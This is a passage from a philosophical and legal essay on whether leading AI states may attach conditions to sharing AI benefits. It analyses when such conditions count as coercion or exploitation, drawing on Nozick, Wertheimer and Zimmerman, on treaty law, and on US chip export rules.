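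That is a fair answer to Nozick, but it doesn't establish that everybody has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves raise the cases of young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. They respond that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so sharing with everyone is the most practical course. Yet contributions can be measured roughly, and payments based on them would favor people who are already well off. English dominates the text on the web, for instance, so a payment for training data would go disproportionately to rich English-speaking countries. People who have never been online would get the least, even though many of them are among the neediest.

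A claim based on contribution is much like a claim to unpaid wages. The recipients have already done the work, so the giver can't also ask them to sign a treaty. But the giver could still reasonably ask them to publish the flaws they find in a shared model, or to pass on their improvements, because scientists expect those who draw on shared knowledge to add to it.

### The right to science

Part of this dispute is already a matter of law for most states. In 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognised a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed this right because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made it a treaty right.

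The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) is an official interpretation of that article but not a binding treaty. On the committee's reading, the benefits of science include products such as vaccines as well as knowledge. States must prioritise access to applications critical to health and other economic and social rights. Developed states should help developing states build up their own science and give them affordable access to results. The committee also recognises a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction, which a country enjoys only in part if it can only rent finished foreign models.

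A state may limit the right only by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society, and in a way compatible with its nature. The committee takes the last requirement to mean that a limit must leave core obligations intact, be the least restrictive way to achieve its aim, and do more good than harm.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring states without a certified safety regime from importing advanced chips. This ban could pass this test, because it would aim to protect life and a large training cluster is not critical to anybody's health. Its defenders would still have to explain why a milder measure, such as allowing the imports and monitoring the chips, wouldn't work. A rule that denied hospitals a tuberculosis-screening tool because of their government's votes at the United Nations would almost certainly fail, because it would restrict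 a critical application without making it any safer.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also accepts the precautionary principle, which says that if an activity might cause unacceptable harm, such as a serious and irreversible threat to life, states should act without waiting for scientific certainty. The committee applies it more readily to the uses of science than to research itself, and places a strict burden of justification on any state that limits the content of research. Monitoring how people use a shared model would therefore be easier to defend than the ban in Scher and colleagues' agreement on research into better training methods.

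The legal argument is weakest against the United States, which has never ratified the Covenant and whose companies control much of what other countries want. China has ratified it, but even among states that have, the duty to foreigners is poorly defined. Besson and Achermann (2026) write in *International cooperation under the human right to science* that recent work on the right has largely failed to engage with international cooperation. Besson describes their volume as the first book-length treatment of the international law in this area. Until lawyers settle what a government owes to people abroad, a poor country could use the Covenant to criticise a condition but would struggle to claim a specific benefit.

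### The case for owing less

Rawls rejected Beitz's extension of his theory. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal and decent peoples must assist "burdened societies", whose circumstances prevent them from maintaining decent institutions. The duty ends once a society can maintain such institutions, even if it remains poor.

Rawls imagined two countries that start out equally wealthy. The first industrialises and saves more, while the second prefers a slower life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought that taxing it to benefit the second would be wrong.

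Rawls's example is persuasive about countries that make such a choice, but children in those countries don't choose, and most countries never had the option of building a frontier AI industry. It also assumes that the first country's growth doesn't harm the second. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. If that happens, the first country's success would be making the second worse off.

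On Rawls's view, a leading AI state would owe a burdened society AI tools that help it run courts, schools or a tax office. The leading state could insist that the tools go to the schools and not to the secret police, since that serves the purpose of the assistance. It could sell or withhold most other things on its own terms. But Rawls thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to subsidise other peoples as an incentive to become more liberal. Requiring political alignment in return for AI's benefits might therefore be objectionable even where the giver owes nothing.

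Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), argued that distributive justice applies only within a state. A state forces its citizens to obey rules and claims to act in their name, so it must justify to them the inequalities that its rules produce. No world government has that relationship with humanity. Nagel accepted a duty to relieve starvation and easily preventable disease abroad, but he regarded agreements between states largely as bargains with no guarantee of fairness. On this view, a country that leads in AI could ask for almost anything in return for chips, as long as it didn't let people starve.

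An ambitious AI agreement would weaken Nagel's premise. A coalition that inspected data centres and destroyed forbidden hardware would act much more like a government than the World Trade Organization does. Nagel could reply that the coalition doesn't claim to act in the name of the states it punishes. But it would be strange if the coalition owed outsiders less merely because it coerced them without claiming to represent them.

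Developers might instead say that they own AI because they made it. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps, then kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Almost anyone would agree that the family deserved to be paid, but it is much harder to believe that they were entitled to keep the design from all other midwives and surgeons while women died in childbirth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that developers can deserve a larger share of the benefits than other people without having an exclusive right to them. An exclusive right would also give everyone else a duty not to use the invention, and anyone who defends such a right has to explain how inventing something can create that duty.

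If developers did have such a right, they could attach nearly any condition to access, including a high price. Their governments couldn't automatically do the same, because a state that used a company's model as a diplomatic reward would be bargaining with the company's property. The American order of June 2026, which overrode Anthropic's choice to serve foreign customers, would need a justification other than the developers' own right, such as public safety.

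### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, avoids much of this dispute because a company would voluntarily give up part of its claim by pledging to donate some of any extreme profits. Once the pledge was legally binding, the company would owe the money by contract, whether or not it had owed anything before.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, as long as nobody knows who will build the most powerful AI, almost everyone, companies included, has an interest in signing an agreement to share the winnings, as a form of insurance. An extra dollar matters less to a winner who is already rich than to a loser. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn 2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene similarly wants people to declare, before they know who will have the technology first, that it won't belong to the winner alone. The insurance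 motive weakens as the likely winners become obvious, since a company confident of winning doesn't need insurance.

Payment under the clause is conditional on the company's profits, not on the recipients' conduct. A company might, for example, promise 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. If it earned $1 trillion in a world economy of $81 trillion, its profits would exceed the threshold by $190 billion and it would owe $38 billion, or $5 each for 7.6 billion people. If the money went only to the nearly 700 million people who, according to Dennis and colleagues, live in extreme poverty, each would get about $54. The argument from need supports paying the poor more, but under the argument from risk everyone is owed some payment.

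The clause is slow to meet need, since a patient who could use help this year gets nothing until some company becomes extremely profitable. A pledge to donate also doesn't settle who will choose the recipients. If a government gained control of the fund, it could add the political conditions that the company had left out.

### When a government refuses

Nearly every proposal for conditional sharing involves negotiating with governments, but many of the claims above belong to individuals. A serious objection is that people shouldn't lose what they are owed because of a decision they neither made nor could prevent. If a government refuses to regulate AI and a leading AI state responds by withdrawing medical tools, patients suffer for a choice their ministers made. The objection is stronger for less democratic countries, because their people have less influence over the refusal. It also applies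 to children in democracies, even if voters there may bear some responsibility for their governments.

Access to AI already varies by country. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025 ChatGPT was unavailable in Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Gemini was unavailable in all of these except Venezuela, and Claude was unavailable in all seven as well as Libya and Myanmar. A penalty for rejecting an AI treaty could also apply to whole countries, though that was not the reason for these exclusions. Such a penalty would deny access to dissidents and nurses as well as heads of state.

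One reply is that entitlements carry duties, including a duty not to endanger others. A right to benefit from AI doesn't entitle a state to chips that it will use for a reckless training run, just as a right to travel doesn't entitle a drunk person to drive. The argument from risk applies equally to every developer. If the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim against an American company that endangers her, she has the same claim against a poor country that hosts a dangerous project. Refusing to supply that project protects her without punishing anyone.

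This is a good defence of hazard-related conditions, even in some cases where innocent people lose out. If a government can't stop criminals from stealing a powerful model, its citizens may have to go without that model, and the giver should then look for a less dangerous way to help them. But the duty not to endanger others can't justify cutting off money for clinics, because the clinics endanger no one. If outsiders become responsible for people whose own state fails them, a government's refusal gives those outsiders more reason to reach its people directly, for example through hospitals or charities.

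A defender of bargaining conditions could accept all this and reply that a catastrophe would be worse. Suppose that withholding a medical system would lead to 1,000 deaths. By this reasoning, with a world population of 8 billion, withholding it would be justified if doing so reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in eight million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a sanction that precisely, so this reasoning could excuse almost any deprivation. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Conn interviewed, raised a similar concern about the ideal of shared benefit. He feared that adding up benefits could allow severe harm to a small group for the sake of a larger total.

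The argument has some merit. Threatening to withhold a benefit from a state that is about to train a dangerous system might prevent enormous harm, and a small risk to innocent people could be justified if the threat had a real chance of working. A leading state that relied on this argument would need evidence that the threat was likely to succeed and that no milder measure would be enough. It would rarely have such evidence when threatening a poor country without an AI programme, where there is little danger to prevent.

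A state that gives something up to avoid endangering others can also be owed compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick, whose view of property otherwise favours developers, considered a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. He thought that those who gain safety from the ban must compensate the people it disadvantages, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. He did not think compensation was owed for a ban on playing Russian roulette with other people's lives.

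Most compute limits would fall between these cases. Training a moderately large model for science or industry is fairly close to driving, so a country that stops for everyone's safety may have a claim to some of AI's benefits in return. Racing to build a system that its own developers can't control is closer to Russian roulette, and a state has no claim to compensation for giving that up. The choice of comparison also affects the baseline for judging whether an offer is coercive, because compensation that a state already deserves for its restraint is not a favour.

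## When does a conditional offer become coercion?

Suppose a country has bought AI chips on the open market for years. Its supplier, a leading AI state, then says the country can buy more only if it accepts on-chip monitoring, which reports how the owner uses each chip, and a cap on the size of its training runs. The supplier calls this an offer because nobody has to buy, but the country considers it a threat, since refusing would end a supply it had planned around.

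The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about the baseline, the situation with which they compare the new terms. Robert Nozick's "Coercion" (1969) made this comparison central to the subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, one party coerces another if it credibly announces that it will make some action less attractive, intends the announcement to prevent that action, and succeeds at least partly because of it. A state that defies a threat has therefore faced only attempted coercion. Nozick linked coercion mainly to threats, which, unlike ordinary offers, would leave a recipient who refuses worse off than the baseline.

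Whether a proposal is coercive depends on how a recipient who refuses would fare compared with the baseline. The wording doesn't show this, since a robber and a company that sells a life-saving drug could both say "your money or your life". Without the proposal, the robber's victim would have kept both, while the patient would have died.

### One proposal, three baselines

Suppose unrestricted chips are worth 10 to the country after it has paid for them. Lost secrecy from monitoring would reduce that value by 1, and projects given up under the training cap would reduce it by 3, so chips on the new terms are worth 6. Having no chips is worth 0.

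| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Loss from refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's open market | 10 | 10 | Threat |
| No supply at all | 0 | 0 | Offer |
| Justice entitles the country to unrestricted chips | 10 | 10 | Threat |
| Justice entitles it to monitored chips without a cap | 9 | 9 | Threat |
| Justice entitles it to no chips | 0 | 0 | Offer |

The open-market baseline is generous to customers because it can count worse terms than usual as a threat. Nozick imagined a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 but one day will supply it only if the addict beats someone up. He called this a threat, although nobody owes an addict drugs. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that this kind of baseline also makes a seller's ordinary price rise a threat. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, concedes that by his own criteria every price rise by a monopolist contains an element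 of threat.

The no-supply baseline is too generous to suppliers. A state could halt all sales in January, then offer in February to resume them if its customer met certain conditions. The customer would have nothing by then, so the same demand would count as an offer merely because a month had passed.

Nozick's best-known example shows the appeal of a baseline that depends on justice. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a task. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes the statistical baseline (what normally happens) from the moral baseline (what ought to happen). The slave gains from the proposal by the statistical baseline. But nobody ought to beat him or own him, so by the moral baseline the owner is making a threat.

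When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The chip terms would then be a threat even if the country had no right to the chips, because it prefers the market as it was before. Some philosophers would go further and let the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case, but then an employer who pays only for work would be threatening any worker who would rather be paid for doing nothing.

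A rival supplier can turn a threat into an offer even if the terms stay the same. In Stevens's variation on the dealer example, the addict can easily buy the same dose elsewhere for $20. The addict then loses nothing by refusing, so the dealer has made only an offer. Likewise, if another power sells the country equally good chips without conditions, the leading state's new terms are just an unattractive offer. If the rival's chips are worth only 5, the country still loses 5 by refusing, so some of the threat remains.

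The breadth of a coalition affects whether its terms are coercive. If the United States and China demanded a training cap together, as in the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, chip importers would face far more pressure than if only one of the two demanded it.

### Does coercion have to violate a right?

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive if and only if the proposer threatens to leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and the recipient has no reasonable choice except to give in. On this account, the threat of losing training chips can't coerce a country that has no claim to them, however badly it wants them, and may not coerce a country with a just claim if it could manage well enough with older hardware.

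This approach can distinguish between demands backed by the same penalty. Kiener contrasts an employer who tells a worker "sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Only the first seems to coerce. Some philosophers who favour moral accounts add that a threat can be illegitimate even if the threatened act is permissible, as in blackmail. For example, reporting a crime is permissible, but threatening to report someone unless he joins a clinical trial puts undue pressure on him.

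The blackmail example poses a problem for bargaining conditions. A state may be free to refuse to sell its chips to anyone, and free to ask other countries for their votes at the United Nations, but it doesn't follow that it may make chip sales depend on those votes. Requiring the buyer to accept monitoring of the chips is much easier to defend because it addresses what the buyer might do with them.

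In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) considers whether a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation is coerced, and argues that the concept of coercion should not depend on rights. Both sides of that dispute treat coercion as a reason to object to a wage bargain, because it takes away freedom. If people had to decide whether the bargain was just before they could call it coercive, the charge of coercion would add nothing to their judgment.

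Zimmerman borrows an example from Daniel Lyons. A donor has funded a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He has no obligation to give, and his cause is just, yet Zimmerman counts the threat as coercive. A leading state that stops selling chips until its customer adopts safety rules is in much the same position. On Zimmerman's view, the state's good cause may justify what it does, but doesn't rule out coercion.

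In discussing AI agreements, it seems clearer to separate whether a condition restricts a state's freedom from whether it is just. A government can accept that a training cap restricts its freedom before it has settled whether the cap is just. Wertheimer's approach remains useful for deciding which pressures are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines for comparison could be useful, depending on the issue at stake.

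Zimmerman's own baseline for suspicious offers is what the recipient could have had if the proposer had not interfered. Suppose a destitute man on an island accepts a job that barely keeps him alive. If his employer has stopped anyone from building boats, the offer is coercive, because without that interference the man could have left and found something better. If the employer had nothing to do with his being stranded, the offer may still be exploitative, but it isn't coercive.

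The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this disagreement may be mostly verbal, since the ban on boats, not the job, coerces the islander. By the same reasoning, a chip customer that wants to complain about an unattractive offer should look at what the supplier has done to the customer's alternatives, such as pressing other manufacturers not to sell to that customer.

### Adding a reward to a threat

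Many AI proposals promise benefits to states that join and penalties to those that refuse. The philosopher Steiner (1975), in *Individual Liberty*, called this combination a "throffer". He defined it as a proposal that leaves the recipient better off than normal if it complies and worse off than normal if it refuses.

If the supplier in the chip case adds free access to a model worth 5, accepting is worth 11, which is more than the open market's 10. Refusing is still worth 0, so the proposal becomes a throffer. If the free access is worth only 2, accepting is worth 8. Steiner would still call this a threat, because the country is worse off than on the open market whether it accepts or refuses.

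Stevens would call the supplier's proposal a throffer, a threat combined with an offer. He objects to Steiner's definition with the example of a man who demands a cow in return for a handful of beans and says he will kill the owner if she refuses. She would rather keep her cow, so both options leave her worse off than normal, yet the demand still includes a payment. Stevens therefore compares the value of each choice with what the same choice would have been worth without the proposal. In the market before the proposal, the country could have monitored its chips and capped its own training, which would have been worth 6. The supplier raises the value of that choice to 8 and makes it impossible to buy chips without restrictions.

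On either definition, adding a reward doesn't remove the threat. The recipient still faces a penalty for refusing, and a larger reward only reduces its loss from giving in or turns that loss into a gain. Stevens's definition also makes clear that a coalition can't answer a complaint about sanctions merely by listing the benefits of membership.

The scheme described by the MIRI Technical Governance Team would be a throffer, an offer combined with a threat, even under the baseline most favourable to its coalition, which is that nobody is entitled to chips. The coalition would reward members with supervised computing. It would withhold chips from outsiders, and it would also restrict their supplies of raw materials for AI hardware and sabotage their prohibited research. The main penalty in Chips for Peace is withholding AI hardware and software, so whether that penalty counts as a threat depends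 on which of the three baselines one accepts.

### When no alternative is acceptable

Some philosophers judge whether a proposal is coercive more by how bad the recipient's alternatives are than by how the proposal changes the recipient's position. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother has sex with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill, and his offer gives the mother an option she lacked. Feinberg still called the offer coercive because she can't refuse it without suffering an unacceptable consequence.

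Accounts differ on what makes a consequence unacceptable. Feinberg relied on how harmful the recipient considers it and how much pressure she feels, whereas Serena Olsaretti uses an objective list of needs. Olsaretti's standard is easier to apply to governments, which may exaggerate how much they need something to get better terms. A state has no needs of this kind apart from those of its residents, so losing a diagnostic system would meet the test much more easily than losing a training cluster.

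Joan McGregor defines coercion as the use of superior bargaining power. On her account, the weaker party must at least depend on the stronger one, for instance because it has nobody else to deal with, and the stronger party must have influence over whether the weaker one suffers a serious harm, such as the loss of life, health or security. The stronger party coerces the weaker one if it takes advantage of this position. Access to a rival supplier or a usable open-weight model would remove the dependence, even if the alternative were somewhat worse than the product on offer.

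These accounts explain why an AI deal can feel compulsory to a poor country even if nobody has threatened it. But they can also make a generous offer count as coercion. A country with an epidemic and no medicine would have to accept a shipment of medicine on nearly any condition. It would be odd to call a provider coercive if it asked only for an accurate count of patients, and odder still if a provider that sent nothing escaped all criticism.

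Kiener reports Michael Garnett's distinction between coercion as a wrong that someone does to the victim and coercion as a bad condition the victim is in, with so few choices that it must accept harsh terms. The country in the epidemic is in such a condition, but the provider has wronged it only if the provider abuses that condition or helped to create it. The country needs more options, and a provider that refused to deal with it would leave it with fewer.

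### Exploitation

A supplier can strike an unfair bargain without threatening anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Exploitation* defines exploiting others as taking unfair advantage of them. An exploitative deal can still leave both sides better off.

Suppose the country in the chip case never had a supplier and has no claim to one. Chips with monitoring and a training cap would be worth 6 to it. The supplier also requires the country to buy all its cloud services from the supplier's companies and to support the supplier in diplomatic disputes. These two conditions reduce the deal's value to the country by 5, so the country is still better off by 1 than with no deal. The supplier has used its position to take nearly all the gain, though no one has threatened the country.

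The harsher terms also reduce the pressure on the country to accept. Zimmerman argues that a proposal coerces only if complying is considerably better for the recipient than refusing. A threat to ruin a $200 jacket unless its owner pays $199, for example, puts little pressure on the owner, who loses almost as much by paying. When the chip deal is worth 6, the country would find it hard to refuse, but when it is worth 1, the country would lose little by refusing. A deal can therefore become less coercive as it becomes more exploitative.

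The remedies differ as well. Someone who makes a coercive threat should withdraw it, which leaves the recipient better off. If an exploitative deal is withdrawn, the recipient loses its small gain. It needs a larger share instead, which it might get by negotiating together with other buyers or finding a second supplier. An outright ban on unfair AI deals could leave poor countries with nothing, even if it was meant to protect them.

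A fair price is hard to specify, however. The supplier may have spent billions developing the technology, and it bears some risk in sharing it. One possible standard is to divide the gains evenly, but a poor country might claim a larger share based on need. In a later book, *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer suggested using the price in a competitive market as the standard, but the market for frontier AI chips has too few sellers for anyone to observe such a price.

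### Four routes to coercion

Dennis and colleagues describe four ways benefit sharing could become coercive. They use the word loosely to include pressure on poorer countries to accept deals that are bad for them, so some of the cases look more like exploitation under the accounts above.

A leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through markets, then offer to ease the restriction for countries that sign an agreement. The agreement might include some benefit sharing but serve mainly to preserve the leading state's advantage. The leading state would be acting like the employer who bans boats and then offers jobs. Easing the restriction is an offer under the no-supply baseline, but it is coercive under Zimmerman's, because the other country would have had the technology if the leading state hadn't interfered. Wertheimer would first ask whether the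 restriction violated a right.

The reason for the restriction matters a great deal. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also restrict chips, but its standards address the danger of the chips themselves. One way to tell a safety restriction from one meant to gain leverage is to ask whether the leading state would have imposed it with no prospect of selling exemptions.

The second route starts with a deal that is good for the recipient. A government runs its schools and tax offices on a foreign AI model, and its own staff lose the skills to do without it. After several years, the provider threatens to cut off access unless the government adopts some policy. This is coercion on nearly every account, because continued service has become normal, the recipient has no substitute, and refusing would lead to serious harm. On Wertheimer's account, it might not be coercion if the recipient had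 no moral claim to continued service.

Clear terms at the start could give the provider a defence against the charge of coercion. If the agreement said that access would end after an illegal training run, a government that conducts one loses only what it had agreed to risk. This defence doesn't cover demands the provider adds later. In Stevens's example, a debtor who owes a million dollars and will pay only in return for a favour is making a threat, even if the creditor is rich and doesn't need the money. In the same way, a provider that has promised five years of access threatens its customer if it demands something extra in the third year before it will continue access, whether or not any hospital depends on the system.

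Dennis and colleagues also warn that well-intentioned safety measures can consolidate the power of those who already lead, as critics of the nuclear non-proliferation regime have long complained. It is harder to find a threat in this case, because a cap on training that every state accepts doesn't single any state out. But the cap still affects states unequally. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, members could keep using existing AI, so the states with the best models would keep their lead while everyone else lost the chance to catch up.

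Exploitation describes an unfair cap better than coercion does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that exploitation can be structural, meaning that a system's rules unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. A cap could be unfair in this sense and still be necessary for safety, in which case the fair response is to keep it and compensate those it holds back. Leading states would be coercing the others if they used penalties to make them sign.

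Who can change the rules later also matters. Under the MIRI team's plan, a technical body could adjust the compute limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days unless the agreement's council objected. That flexibility is sensible when training methods are improving quickly, but a state could accept one limit and soon face a stricter one. Its consent therefore covers less than the treaty's text suggests, unless it has a real say on the council.

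The last of the four routes is control over how a recipient uses what it gets. Chips might contain devices that let outsiders monitor them. Dennis and colleagues see a basic conflict with self-determination, because a country that accepts AI resources in order to run its own affairs then can't use them as it likes. But controls that are part of the deal from the beginning are conditions of an offer, at least where the recipient had no prior claim to unrestricted chips. The recipient's loss of some independence can still be serious, even if coercion didn't cause it.

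Kiener distinguishes coercion through threats from physical coercion, such as imprisonment, which doesn't depend on the victim's choice. A chip that physically blocks large training runs is closer to physical coercion, because the supplier doesn't need to threaten anyone once the block is in place. The country's only real choice came when it bought the chips, so whether it was coerced depends on whether it was free to refuse them then. The same device could also help a supplier take the second route, because a state that can switch off another state's chips can threaten to do so, even if it installed the switch purely for safety.

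### May a state be pressed to stop a dangerous project?

None of this shows that coercion is always wrong. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is making a threat, and most people are glad that he can. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not compel people for their own good but may do so to protect others. Immanuel Kant called coercion a hindrance to freedom, but thought it could be justified when it stops someone from hindering another person's freedom.

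The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that a company outside the coalition could make enormous profits if its AI project succeeded, but wouldn't have to answer for the damage if it failed. The people it endangers in other countries never agreed to the risk. On this view, their governments appear to be justified in threatening the developer's state to make it stop such a reckless project.

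Philosophers could accept this argument whichever account of coercion they prefer. Someone who follows Wertheimer would say that cutting off a state's chips doesn't coerce it, because the state has no right to endanger everyone, while someone who follows Zimmerman would call it justified coercion. Both would still have to decide what a coalition must show before it applies pressure.

It needs good evidence that the project is dangerous. The police officer can see the gun, but governments and researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a state may sincerely believe that it can control the system it is building. Stopping the project would be easy to justify if the chance of disaster were one in ten, but if it were one in ten billion, the coalition would be imposing a large and certain loss to prevent a very unlikely one. Yet if the coalition waits until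 it is certain, it could be too late to act.

The pressure should also be limited to reducing the danger. A coalition that cuts off a state's chips to stop a reckless training run can't use this defence to demand a change in foreign policy before restoring the supply.

Kant's theory raises a further difficulty, because he thought that where there is no public authority, people in a dispute have "no judge competent to render a verdict having rightful force". States are largely in that position with each other. If a coalition decides that a project is too dangerous, writes the rules and enforces them, it is acting as judge in its own case, and its members may profit if a competitor stops. Independent inspectors and a right of appeal would reduce this problem.

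A state under pressure can also reply that its accusers must accept the same limits. If the United States demanded that another state stop training large models while American companies trained larger ones, it would be committing the wrong it claimed to be preventing. Other countries would have an equally good reason to press the United States, and they could reasonably suspect that it cared more about its lead than about their safety.

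This reply has limits, because a dangerous project doesn't become permissible when a rival is running one too. A drunk driver who takes another drunk driver's keys is a hypocrite, but the roads are safer, and the second driver still has no right to drive. The hypocrisy does affect whether the enforcer may demand obedience or claim to act for everyone. It also weakens the safety argument, since slowing a cautious competitor could leave a more reckless enforcer in front.

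The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues meets this challenge fairly well because its members would stop their own work on superintelligence. O'Keefe also requires members to regulate their frontier developers, and suggests that they adopt procedures to discourage the most powerful members from acting unilaterally. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to secure a lead while slowing its adversaries is much more vulnerable to it, because the coalition offers those adversaries no matching restraint. A defender of the plan would have to show that the democracies' own projects were safe enough not to need any.

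### Treaties signed under pressure

Under international law, only the most extreme kind of pressure invalidates an agreement. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. Withholding chips is not force in this sense, so a country that signed an AI treaty to get chips couldn't use Article 52 to escape it.

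The countries that drafted the Convention argued over this point. Nineteen states, most of them from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would let states abandon treaties too easily, since nearly every negotiation involves some economic pressure. The sponsors agreed not to press their amendment to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration. It condemned the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into concluding a treaty, in violation of sovereign equality and freedom of consent. The declaration doesn't itself make such a treaty void.

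Kiener observes that pressure can be serious enough to be wrongful interference without being serious enough to invalidate consent, which is a philosophical reason to treat the two questions separately. If someone signs a contract because of a threat to break his window, the threat is wrong but may not release him from the contract. Likewise, a country could have a fair complaint about how a leading state got it to sign a treaty and still have to obey the treaty.

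The International Court of Justice considered economic pressure in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar import quota by 90% in 1983, and imposed a full trade embargo in 1985. Nicaragua argued that these measures amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs. The court held that customary international law prohibits a state from coercing another over choices the other is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. But it declined to treat these economic measures as a breach of that rule, reasoning that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to.

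That exception mattered in the case itself because the United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956, and the court found that the embargo violated it. The court treated aid differently because giving it is more voluntary, and ending it would undermine such a treaty only in exceptional circumstances. A country that receives AI access as a favour would therefore have a weak legal claim if its provider cut it off. A country with a treaty that promised access for a fixed period would have a much stronger claim, although a national security clause might still allow the provider to withdraw.

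The UN General Assembly had taken a harder line in its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. A poor country could cite this against a demand for diplomatic support in return for chips. But the assembly's resolutions don't bind states as treaties do, and the 1986 judgment shows how much economic pressure the law has tolerated in practice.

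Article 52 is a greater obstacle to the most forceful plans for an AI halt. If a coalition obtained a state's signature by threatening to bomb its data centres, the treaty would be void unless the threat was lawful under the Charter. A state that refused to sign wouldn't be bound by the treaty's compute limits either, because a treaty can't bind a state without its consent. The Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, but it would be very hard to argue that a training run is one. Seeking authorisation from the UN Security Council would be legally safer. A coalition led by the United States and China would control two of the five vetoes, but it would still need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

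## What conditions do powerful states attach to AI access today?

Governments already attach conditions to AI access, even without a treaty. The United States changed its terms for exporting AI chips several times between January 2025 and December 2026. In return for access, its officials mostly asked for safeguards to keep chips from reaching China, or for business for American companies. They rarely asked for anything that would directly reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

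### The AI Diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to set how much AI hardware each country could have. Its AI Diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

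Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, kept nearly unrestricted access. The bureau chose them for two reasons. Their governments had taken steps against diversion (passing chips on to a forbidden buyer), and their business environment would steer firms towards uses of AI that served security and foreign policy goals shared with Washington. The second reason, which the bureau stated openly, is a test of political alignment.

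At the other extreme, the bureau kept its existing strict controls on Macau and 22 countries. Perkins Coie, an American law firm, lists China, Russia and Iran among them, but also Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, whose people have some of the strongest claims based on need. The rule governed who could own the hardware and added no limits on using American models over the internet.

Every other country fell in the middle. Each could import roughly 50,000 high-end chips in total between 2025 and 2027, by Perkins Coie's conversion. Its government could get up to double that by promising to protect the chips in line with American security interests. A company that passed a security review got a separate allowance in each country, which by the same conversion would have reached about 320,000 chips in 2027. The bureau set this allowance about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most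 advanced models to need, in effect limiting compute for everyone except the United States and its closest allies.

The scheme also limited American cloud companies. A company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, however well that country protected its chips.

The bureau also introduced a rule under which exporters would need a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would normally refuse licences for exports outside the favoured countries. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained such weights even once could keep the model's abilities permanently. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a more capable model was already free to download.

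The bureau feared weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks, among other things, and wanted time to develop safety measures before the strongest models spread. Its policy came closer to the safety rationale than any other American policy of this period. But the bureau also wanted to preserve American technological leadership, and keeping most of the world a year behind would have served that aim just as well.

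On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody ever had to comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the diplomatic harm of giving dozens of countries second-tier status. It didn't discuss whether the rule would have reduced catastrophic risk. The same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's. This warning made the obvious alternative supplier less attractive, which matters on Zimmerman's account of coercion.

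### Deals in place of tiers

The Trump administration preferred to sell AI abroad. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies can offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. If officials approve a package, they promote it abroad and may help with export licences and finance. This is mainly export promotion, and it counts as benefit sharing only where it reaches people the market would not have served.

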